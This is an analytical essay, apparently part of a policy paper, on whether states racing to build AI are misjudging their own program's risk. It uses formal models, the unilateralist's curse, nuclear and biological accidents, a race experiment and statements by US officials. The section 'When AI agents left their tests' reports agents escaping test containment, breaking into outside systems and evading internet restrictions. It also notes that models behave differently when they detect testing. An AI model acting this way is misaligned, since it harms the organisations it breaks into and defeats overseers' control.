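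Governments don't know *a*, so the formula should use the average of their guesses, weighted by how likely each one is. This average can be much higher than the most likely guess. Suppose officials are 80 percent sure that their developers understand the problem and that *a* is only 0.05, but see a 20 percent chance that the developers have badly misunderstood it and *a* is 0.90. The average is then 0.22. These officials think their program is probably four times safer than the rival's, yet by their own estimates racing raises global risk from 0.20 to 0.212.

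A program is also more likely to win a race if it hurries. Suppose our developers are equally likely to be careful, with a risk of 0.05 and a 40 percent chance of winning, or hurried, with a risk of 0.15 and an 80 percent chance of winning. Then *a* still averages 0.10 and *w* still averages 0.6. But the probability that our system wins and then causes a catastrophe is 0.07, not 0.06, the product of the averages, because most of our wins come when we have hurried.

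### How a small error becomes a large one

In Tan's basic model, the harm from a catastrophe drops out of the choice between going first and going second because it is equally likely either way. It comes back if a state thinks the two systems differ in safety. Let π_self be the probability that our system is safe and π_rival the probability that the rival's is. When the winner takes everything, going first is better than going second by

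π_self × *V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival).

The last term is the saviour premium. It measures the expected harm we think we prevent by deploying our system before the rival deploys a more dangerous one. Setting the whole expression to zero gives the value above which we should go first:

*V* = (*I* − *D*(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self.

With *I* at 10, *D* at 100 and both systems safe with probability 0.8, the threshold is 12.5. If we put the rival's probability at only 0.7, the premium is 10, which exactly offsets the investment, and the threshold falls to zero. We would then deploy a system of almost no value to keep the rival from going first. But if the true probability for our own system is 0.6 and the rival's is still 0.7, the premium is −10, and the threshold should have been 20/0.6, or about 33.

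| Probability that our system is safe (rival's: 0.7) | Threshold when *D* = 100 | Threshold when *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −112.5 |
| 0.7 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.6 | 33.3 | 183.3 |

A negative threshold means that the state would go first even with a system that was worth less than nothing to it.

If a state overestimates the probability that its own system is safe by ε, going first looks better than it is by ε(*V* + *D*). Suppose the system is worth 20 and *D* is 100. A state that puts the probability of safety at 0.8 when it is really 0.6 thinks going first is better by 16, when it is actually worse by 8. The value of the system accounts for only 4 of that error of 24, and the catastrophe accounts for the other 20. With *D* at 1,000, the total error is 204. An error of the same size about the system's value would distort the comparison far less.

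Tan concludes that those who most fear a catastrophe and think their rival careless have the strongest incentive to race. Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies, including Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, each of whom has presented his company as a safeguard against less responsible developers. Tan also predicts that a warning shot could speed up a race between states that each believe themselves safer, because a higher *D* increases the premium.

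That prediction assumes that a state learns from the accident only how bad a catastrophe would be. If the accident happens in its own program, the state should also lower π_self. With *D* at 100, lowering π_self from 0.8 to 0.65 raises the threshold from zero to about 23. Once the state thinks its rival's program is safer than its own (π_self < π_rival), the premium becomes negative, and a larger *D* restrains the state instead of driving it forward.

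### Why both rivals cannot be the safer one

If American officials believe that *a* is lower than *b*, and Chinese officials believe the opposite, at least one group is wrong, but both can still act on their beliefs. Suppose each state estimates its own risk at 0.10 and the other's at 0.20, when both are actually 0.20. In the single-winner picture, each thinks that entering the race lowers global risk from 0.20 to 0.14, but it stays at 0.20. If racing hastily then raises both states' risks to 0.30, global risk increases by half, even though each state meant to reduce it.

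A related problem arises even among people who share goals. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for such actions to happen too often when any one of several parties can act alone, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgment.

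"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" models an initiative with a true value *V**, which each party estimates with a random error. If *p* is the probability that one party wrongly thinks a harmful initiative worthwhile, the probability that at least one of *N* parties does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For an initiative whose true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, *p* is about 16 percent. The probability that at least one party acts is then 29 percent with two parties and about 50 percent with four. The model assumes that the parties are not selfish and that their estimates are not too optimistic on average.

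The model assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. That assumption fits decisions about whether a certain kind of system is safe enough to deploy at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* applies the curse to such decisions, arguing that even developers who try to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may determine the result. Tan also uses the term for the saviour premium, but the assumption fits less well there, because a would-be saviour believes that it matters very much who acts.

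Suppose several states have equally safe systems, each judges its own system's safety with a typical error of 10 percentage points, and the most optimistic state deploys first. That state will have overestimated its system's safety by an average of 5.6 points if there are two states and 11.6 points if there are five. A state that is ready to deploy while others with equally safe systems hesitate therefore has some evidence that it has overestimated its own system's safety.

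Bidders at auctions face the same problem. The winner is often whoever most overestimated the prize, so experienced bidders lower their bids. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the equivalent correction for their model, assuming that the true values of initiatives vary as much as the errors in estimating them. Each party should act only if the initiative looks better than doing nothing by at least 0.54 standard deviations when there are two parties, or one standard deviation when there are four.

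Suppose the government in our running example similarly corrects its estimate, giving equal weight to its own view that its program is safer and to a starting assumption that the two programs are equally dangerous. This halves the gap between the programs, so *a* becomes 0.15 while *b* stays at 0.20. Racing then lowers global risk by only 0.03 in the single-winner picture and raises it by 0.12 in the parallel picture, where both programs can fail. A government unsure which picture is right would need to be 80 percent confident in the single-winner picture to claim that its program made the world safer, compared with 57 percent before the correction.

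Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, and many advances began with someone who ignored the prevailing opinion. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that successes may be easier to remember, and that pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. Rival states building AI are under little pressure to conform, and competition pushes them to act. People could have dealt with the consequences if Ellsberg had been wrong, but they may not be able to if a state deploys an AI system it cannot control.

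A state can also misjudge its rival. Bostrom and colleagues point to Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and at first decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when the war began because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the threat.

### Three accidents in weapons programs

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen device called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the actual yield was 15. They had underestimated how much its new fuel would add to the explosion, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. Within hours, fallout reached three inhabited atolls and exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation. It also fell on a Japanese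 fishing boat, whose radio operator died later that year.

The famous miscalculation of the yield may not have been the mistake that hurt the islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US government, argue that an explosion of the planned size would still have sent fallout over Rongelap and Rongerik. Another test in the series, at 7 megatons, produced a cloud of similar size, and every test at Bikini that spring contaminated Rongelap to some extent. The planners had a rule that the zone of dangerous fallout must not include inhabited islands, and they went ahead believing they had met it.

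Competition with the Soviet Union had set the pace of the program, but the error in the predicted yield is hard to blame on haste because it came from a gap in knowledge. Other choices put speed or information ahead of safety. The Defense Nuclear Agency's history *Castle Series, 1954* (1982) records that forecasters reported less favourable winds the night before the test, some of them blowing towards Rongelap, and that the commanders did not postpone. The scientists placed the device on a reef because they needed to surround it with instruments, though they knew that pulverised coral would increase the fallout nearby. They used barges for most of the other tests, partly to avoid this.

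Bravo's scientific leaders were not generally reckless. Kunkle and Ristvet report that after Bravo they cancelled the test of another device, already assembled on site, because Bravo's success had made the device obsolete and the test might have produced the largest American explosion ever. A program can take its risks seriously and still misjudge the size of an explosion by a factor of more than two, as well as where the fallout will land.

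Haste played a larger part in the accident at Windscale, in north-west England. Britain had hurriedly built two reactors there to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. By 1957 the government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international ban on testing could prevent one. As Lorna Arnold recounts in *Windscale 1957* (1992), managers used the reactors to make bomb materials that the reactors were not designed to produce. They also waited longer between the controlled heatings that released energy stored in the graphite core.

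In October 1957 the operators began one of these heatings, which they had done before and expected to be routine. The temperature sensors were placed where the core got hottest during normal running, not where it got hottest during a heating. The operators thought from the readings that the core was cooling too early, so they heated it again. Fuel caught fire and burned for at least a day before it was put out. The authorities banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland, and a 2007 reassessment estimated that the release might have caused around 240 cancers. It would have been worse without the filters on the reactor chimneys. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding them late in construction, and some of his colleagues had called them "Cockcroft's follies".

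The Soviet officers who ran the anthrax plant at Sverdlovsk also relied on filters. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek says that in 1979 workers removed a clogged filter, their supervisor failed to record this in the log, and the next shift started production without it. He says the plant was working around the clock to supply the Soviet arsenal and staff were in a hurry to get home. Alibek heard the story secondhand from colleagues, but the deaths fit a leak. In 1994, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped the victims for *Science* and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow band downwind of the plant. Meselson had earlier considered the official story about contaminated meat plausible.

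These cases are famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often states misjudge such risks. They do show that a program's own safety evidence can mislead the people running it. The sensors at Windscale worked, and the fallout planners at Bikini followed a procedure, but the sensors and the procedure gave false reassurance because they were poorly suited to the situation.

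In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the record of American nuclear forces to test two theories. According to the first, good management, training and backup systems can make a dangerous organisation extremely reliable. According to the second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct a fault. There had been no accidental nuclear war, which seemed to support the first theory, but Sagan found many more close calls than he had expected.

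Several near-accidents with nuclear weapons occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. At a base in Montana, officers rushing to ready new missiles improvised arrangements that could have let them launch without proper authority. In Duluth, a guard shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off an alarm meant to warn nearby bases of sabotage. At one base in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed aircraft, believing war had begun. The sabotage alarm was a safety measure, and Sagan argues that adding safeguards can create new ways for a system to fail. He also found that military organisations learned less from such events than they could have, because reporting a mistake invited blame and officers tended to describe a narrow escape as proof that the system worked.

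Defenders of the first theory can reply that none of these close calls ended in a nuclear explosion, which is what a reliable system should achieve. The record is not enough to determine fully how much of this was due to skill and how much to luck. For a state that relies on premise 4, the more worrying finding is that an organisation which records its near misses as successes will become more confident with each one.

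### When AI agents left their tests

AI developers had their own series of accidents in 2026. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI's technical report says the company did not establish until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

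On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest of these tests was in April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. On September 20 another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training, more than a month after the company had strengthened its controls.

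The companies had assessed such dangers beforehand. OpenAI rates its models by what they could do if someone misused them or they escaped control. In February 2026 it treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the top level, "Critical", and on September 1 it gave Astra that rating. OpenAI had therefore recognised five months before the attack that its models might be able to do serious damage, but it wrongly expected its test environment to contain them.

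Anthropic had rated danger as well as capability. In a 2025 pilot report, it judged the risk that misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not completely negligible". METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed. The rating depended partly on Anthropic's ability to monitor its models, and the 2026 break-ins are evidence about that ability. They don't prove that the rating was wrong, because they involved more capable successors and happened during badly configured tests.

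None of these ratings is a probability that could be used for *a*. A "Critical" rating means that a model could do great harm, and "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. A government would have to turn such labels into numbers to compare *a* with *b*, and the developers whose programs it was judging would know best what the labels meant.

The tests behind the ratings have another weakness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. A good result may therefore be accurate for the test conditions but misleading elsewhere, like the instrument readings at Windscale. The paper also warns that apparent success in controlling advanced AI could make companies and governments complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have led to complacency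 about nuclear weapons.

How much a break-in should change a state's estimate depends on how likely the break-in would have been if the safeguards were reliable. Suppose our government thinks there is a five in six chance that its developers' safeguards are reliable, which would make *a* 0.05, and a one in six chance that they are unreliable, which would make *a* 0.35. The average is 0.10, as in the running example. Suppose also that the probability of a break-in during the year is 0.2 if the safeguards are reliable and 0.8 if they are unreliable.

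| Break-ins so far | Chance that the safeguards are unreliable | Average *a* | Global risk if we race | Global risk if we stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 17% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| One | 44% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two, at separate developers | 76% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The first break-in removes most of the benefit of racing, and the second makes racing the more dangerous choice. The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the two break-ins are independent pieces of evidence and reveal nothing about the rival. If Chinese developers use similar methods and safeguards, *b* should rise too, and racing might still be the less dangerous choice. The government would then have learned that both programs are more dangerous than it thought, which weakens its case for relying on the single-winner picture and gives it more reason to want a common rule.

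The incidents can also be interpreted more favourably. They did limited damage, nobody permanently lost control of a system, and most occurred in tests designed to find dangerous abilities. The companies investigated and published their findings, and OpenAI let outsiders examine its worst failure. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits during internal tests. In that case the company's safeguards worked as intended. Developers who disclose failures also give themselves and others a chance to correct them, unlike the Soviet officials who blamed contaminated meat.

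Both interpretations can be partly right. The disclosures are good evidence that the companies correct mistakes once they know about them. But OpenAI's delay in recognising its own agents is evidence that it may not learn of a mistake in time. If control over a much more capable system were lost, someone else might have less than a week to notice.

### What experts estimate

A government could ask independent experts instead of its own developers, but the experts' estimates vary widely. In the 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, the median estimate for human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The averages were higher, between about 14 and 19 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. *Triple Risk* reports that 40 percent of respondents saw at least an even chance of an earlier stage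 of the danger, the emergence of power-seeking AI, by 2043.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute organised a tournament in which specialists and successful general forecasters debated the same risks for months. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median general forecaster at 0.38 percent. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

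Individual estimates differ even more. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has put the chance of extinction below 0.01 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within ten years is one of the few estimates from the months after the 2026 incidents, and he works for a developer. The large surveys predate the incidents, so they cannot show whether many experts have since changed their minds.

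The general forecasters have the better record on most subjects, which is a reason to take their low figure seriously. But in the same tournament they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the general forecasters, who were more optimistic about safety, did so by more. Someone who misjudges the speed of progress can still be right about its danger.

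These estimates cover the whole world and do not separate American programs from Chinese ones, so they can suggest how large *a* and *b* might be, but not which is larger. If experts' estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of more than ten, a government has little basis for confidence that its own program is half as risky as its rival's. It would need evidence that compares the two programs directly.

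### Evidence about the rival

Some such evidence exists, and it favours the American companies. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, graded seven developers on their safety practices. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

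Both comparisons have limits. The institute's grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. None of the seven companies scored above a D for its plans to control AI at least as capable as humans, and losing control is the danger that matters most here. The American government has an interest in the result of its own comparison, and resistance to hostile instructions is only one part of safety. A model that strangers can easily hijack won't necessarily escape its developer's control.

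A supporter of premise 4 could add that China's failures may be worse than anyone outside the country knows. The Soviet Union concealed a serious nuclear accident during the Cold War. Eleven days before the Windscale fire, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at its Mayak plant in the Urals, and the authorities evacuated about 10,000 people over the following two years. The government did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. Anyone who compared the two countries' published records in 1958 would have concluded that the British program was the more dangerous.

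This is a good reason not to infer that *a* is higher than *b* just because American companies have reported more accidents, but a weaker reason to think that *b* is higher. When a rival publishes little, a government has to rely on its own assumptions, and a government that wants to race has a motive to assume the worst about that rival. Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, so outsiders can test the finished products. But the 2026 break-ins occurred inside American companies during testing, and nobody outside China can easily see what happens at that stage in Chinese companies.

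A safer developer can still have the more dangerous program. The leading companies build the most capable systems, and they reach each new level of capability before anyone has experience controlling it. In Gan's full-speed race, most of the global risk comes from the leader even though it learns about safety faster, partly because the follower has less time to fail. So better grades for today's models alone would not establish premise 4, which compares the systems each country would have built by the end of the race.

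## How to tell a biased discount from a rational one

A government that knows little about its rival's program, and not much more about its own, can easily settle on whatever risk estimate suits its policy. Outsiders seldom see that estimate, but they can check whether the government's statements and decisions are consistent.

### Four tests

Premises 1 and 2 could justify giving a risk less weight, but not lowering the estimate of it. One test for bias is therefore how the estimate changes when the rival speeds up. If news that China is training a larger model makes American developers hurry, they have less time for safety work, so the estimate should rise.

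Suppose a government puts the risk of its own program at 0.10 and gives it full weight. After news about its rival, it raises the estimate to 0.12 but halves the weight, so the risk counts as 0.06 in its decision. Another government keeps the full weight but cuts its estimate to 0.06. Both will build equally fast, but the government that still sees a 12 percent chance of catastrophe should be more willing to pay for emergency plans, containment research and other precautions that cost money rather than time. If a government says it races only because of its rival, yet refuses even cheap precautions like these, it has probably lowered its estimate as well.

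A rival's program can still provide evidence about safety. If China ran a comparable system for years without losing control of it, that record would give every state a reason to lower its estimate of the risk from its own program.

Another test is whether a government applies the same standard of evidence to claims about its rival and claims about accidents in its own program. "China will overtake us" and "our system could escape" are both forecasts of things that have not happened. A government that accepts the first on an analyst's judgment should not demand a demonstration before it takes the second seriously.

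A government can apply the same standard of evidence to two risks and still act on the worse one at a lower probability. A precaution that costs $1 billion and prevents $20 billion in harm is worthwhile if the harm is more than 5 percent likely. If it prevents $100 billion in harm, the harm need only be more than 1 percent likely. A government that thinks defeat would be worse than a catastrophe can apply the lower threshold to defeat, but it is then no longer making the small-share argument.

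A state that races only because its rival does should accept a slowdown that binds both sides and can be verified by inspectors. Refusing suggests it has another reason to race, such as wanting the benefits of winning or thinking the risk is negligible. Refusal doesn't prove bias, however, and a state that is behind may have a good reason to refuse, because a joint slowdown would preserve its rival's lead.

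Finally, a state's estimate of the risk from its own program should rise when accidents occur. An estimate that no accident could change does not rest on evidence. Likewise, people who predict disaster should lower their estimates if systems with the abilities they feared run for a long time without harm.

### What people do in a small race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave when developing AI safely is slower. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After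 the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. When it ended, the company in front won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level.

A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a company that chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk. Players could see their accumulated risk on the screen, so they did not have to estimate it.

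The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that an earlier test of each person's appetite for risk would predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people and found that the opponent's last move mattered most. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe too were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model.

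The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a lead slightly increased the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

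The game's rules help show whether copying a reckless opponent is a bias or a good strategy. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules, if neither side changes its choice.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
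| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 percent, playing Unsafe is better whatever the opponent does. At 60 and 90 percent, the race is a trust game, in which a player does best by matching the opponent. The strongest pattern in the data is therefore roughly what a sensible player would do, so it is not evidence that people misjudged the danger.

People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum of 90 percent as with 60 percent, which is harder to explain as strategy. At 60 percent, Safe is the better plan only if the opponent is at least 68 percent likely to play Safe, while at 90 percent a 3 percent chance is enough. A player who worked this out would be far more careful in the 90 percent group. The calculation is rough because real players could change course between rounds, but it suggests that many followed their opponent without paying enough attention to the size of the risk.

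A setback in the game harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the states on both sides. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that their main findings come from patterns that they had not predicted and that do not establish cause and effect.

### Why hawkish advice persuades

A leader deciding whether to race hears advice from hawks, who distrust the rival, and doves, who would rather negotiate. In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argue that psychological biases make the hawks more persuasive than they should be. They took errors that psychologists had documented, mostly in experiments unrelated to conflict, asked how each would affect a leader in a dispute, and found that almost all of them favored the hawks.

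Some of these errors would make the premises of the racing argument look stronger than they are. People tend to overrate themselves. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors considered themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, though about a third succeed. A government with the same habit would too easily accept premise 4, that its own program is no more dangerous than the rival's.

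A different error can make Premise 1 seem more plausible. In a 1967 experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers believed. They relied heavily on the essay even when told that the writer had been assigned a side. An official who makes this mistake sees a rival racing and concludes that it is determined to race, overlooking how much the rival may be reacting to the official's own country.

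People also neglect the chance that a situation will never arise. Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a game with a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage, where players could have $30 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $45. When people had to choose in advance, 74 percent took the "certain" $30. When the researchers presented the same odds as a single gamble, a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45, 58 percent preferred the $45. Kahneman and Renshon think Israeli hawks reasoned this way when they opposed returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt in the 1970s. The territory would help Israel if war came, but returning it could make war less likely. People who argue that "whoever wins AI wins" similarly focus on how a race would end and ignore whether restraint could prevent one.

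People often take risks to avoid a certain loss. Most prefer a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900, although the average loss is the same. A leader who sees a shrinking lead as a certain loss may therefore accept a gamble that could end in catastrophe. People also tend to judge intended harm more severely than accidental harm, which may make a rival's victory seem worse than an equally damaging accident at home.

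Overconfidence has the most direct link to war. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued that leaders often overestimate their military strength and underestimate the toll of a war. Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested the connection in 2006 with a war game in which volunteers ran fictional countries. Players who attacked without provocation were especially likely to have overrated themselves beforehand, though the effect was statistically significant only among men. Kahneman and Renshon's magazine article *Why Hawks Win* gives the example of a French general who said at the start of the First World War that he would conquer Europe if he had 700,000 men.

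Overconfidence can make a government in an AI race either more or less cautious. A government that is too sure of winning might think it has time for precautions. Overconfidence in its ability to control its own systems is more dangerous, because it makes those precautions seem unnecessary.

### From the laboratory to governments

Laboratory findings may not apply to ministers, who have experience, staff and much more at stake than volunteers. Experience can help, since veteran traders of sports memorabilia show little of the usual reluctance to part with what they own. But it doesn't always help, and professional financial analysts in another study were as overconfident as students. Researchers also found much less unrealistic optimism among Japanese participants than among Canadians, so results from American laboratories may not describe Chinese officials.

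Governments also decide in groups, whose members might correct each other's mistakes. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in three large experiments and found that groups were just as prone to the biases as individuals. Whether one member had the final say or all decided together made no significant difference. This weakens the objection, but temporary experimental groups lack the specialist departments and months of argument that can go into a real decision.

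A harder problem is that hawks are sometimes right. Kahneman and Renshon point to the British politicians who distrusted Hitler in the 1930s, and they think it reasonable to demand much better than even odds before trusting a dangerous adversary. They also accept that nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision. Their list is therefore most useful as a guide to what to look for in leaders' statements and actions.

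### Trump's "hoax"

When Trump called the fear of AI "a hoax", he made a claim about probability, which competition with China cannot support. *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports that on September 13 he connected the race to the risks, suggesting that winning would help address them. That could be true if the winner used its lead for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that Aschenbrenner argued for racing partly because a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" some of it to get safety right. But Trump opposed slowing down, which left unexplained how winning would make the technology safer.

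He also spoke about China with unsupported certainty. Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) reports that on November 20 he said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad because "China will take all of them". The remarks it quotes include no evidence for this. Yet CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he dismissed AI developers' warnings about loss of control, attributing them to a "sick conspiracy". He should have rejected his own claim about China too, by the standard he applied to those warnings.

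His administration's actions are more mixed. In June 2026 it banned two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, Garekar reports. The danger was misuse, not loss of control, but the ban shows that the government was willing to hold back an American developer despite competition with China when it believed in the danger. The administration has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Supporters of such sales reply that the sales keep China dependent on American technology.

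Nobody has offered Trump a joint slowdown that inspectors could verify, and his talks with Xi in November don't show how he would respond to one. If he refused, fear of China could not be his only reason for racing. His "hoax" remark already implies that he has other reasons.

His language changed after the summer's break-ins, but not immediately. In September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, he was still denying the danger. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). He may have raised his estimate of the danger slightly, or he may have chosen softer words for a summit, and he has never given a figure that would show which.

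### Sacks's reply to the companies

On September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, David Sacks told him and Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without government permission, an antitrust exemption or a new approval process. He added that the companies already had a business reason for caution, because they would be liable for the damage if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

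A company that fears its own system can make that system safer without waiting for a law. If several programs are dangerous at once, doing so helps even if no other company follows. But in Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Two dominant competitors that agreed to slow down might also have to defend the agreement in an antitrust case.

Sacks's reply is hard to reconcile with his warnings about China. In August he had said of a plan for federal testing, "China's gonna win if we do this," according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account that favours him. The day after his post, he told CBS News that the Chinese "will race ahead" if the United States paused all development, as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports. But if two companies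 set the pace of frontier AI development in the United States, a voluntary slowdown would reduce the country's lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length, so someone whose main worry was China should object to both.

Sacks could answer, perhaps correctly, that pacing is milder than a complete pause, or that waiting for official approval would take longer. He would then be objecting to the length of the delay or to the regulator, and China would matter only because it made any delay harmful, including the one he had invited.

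Unlike Trump, he has not dismissed the danger. In May 2025 he called a superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate worry, but said people were exaggerating it to a level for which there was "simply no evidence". In his September post he admitted, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Independent evaluators could tell him what is there, but he rejected METR as too closely connected to Anthropic. If he is right about METR, that is a reason to find other evaluators. In response to the accidents, he said that after Hugging Face it made business sense for the two companies to give up some power for reliability. He was acknowledging a problem, but it is unclear from this whether he now thinks a catastrophe is more likely.

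Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve itself, here by burdening newer competitors. Trump, as Garekar quotes him, raised the opposite danger by asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can hardly both ruin the companies and protect them from competition. Asking for rules that would ruin them is a sign of sincerity, but Sacks has reason to be suspicious if the rules would protect them. The details of the rules would help to show which effect is more likely. A limit that applied only to the most powerful models would burden Anthropic and OpenAI most, whereas an expensive licence for every developer would suit them better than a start-up.

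### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so its statements about danger also affect investors. It is not obvious whether its financial interest favors overstating the danger or understating it. Asianet Newsable notes that a slower pace could save Anthropic billions of dollars in training costs but could also help competitors catch up. A warning can also advertise how powerful a product is.

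Claims about China deserve the same suspicion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and profit from policies meant to win the race. It is unreasonable for officials to discount Amodei's warnings because he sells AI but accept warnings about China from other people who sell it.

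Amodei does better than Trump or Sacks on some of the tests. He still describes the danger as serious, and he argues that competition limits what his company can do, which is a reason to give the danger less weight in a decision without claiming that it is less likely. He has said he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he called for a slower pace after the accidents. But in February Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and it has kept building. That is consistent with his stated beliefs only if a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as he says, and he should support that forecast as carefully as his forecasts about AI.

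In one of those forecasts, made in September, he wrote that within six to 12 months AI could be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to Garekar. If no system comes close to that by September 2027, he should revise his views. People who dismissed the danger should likewise revise theirs if there is a serious accident.

### Chinese officials' statements

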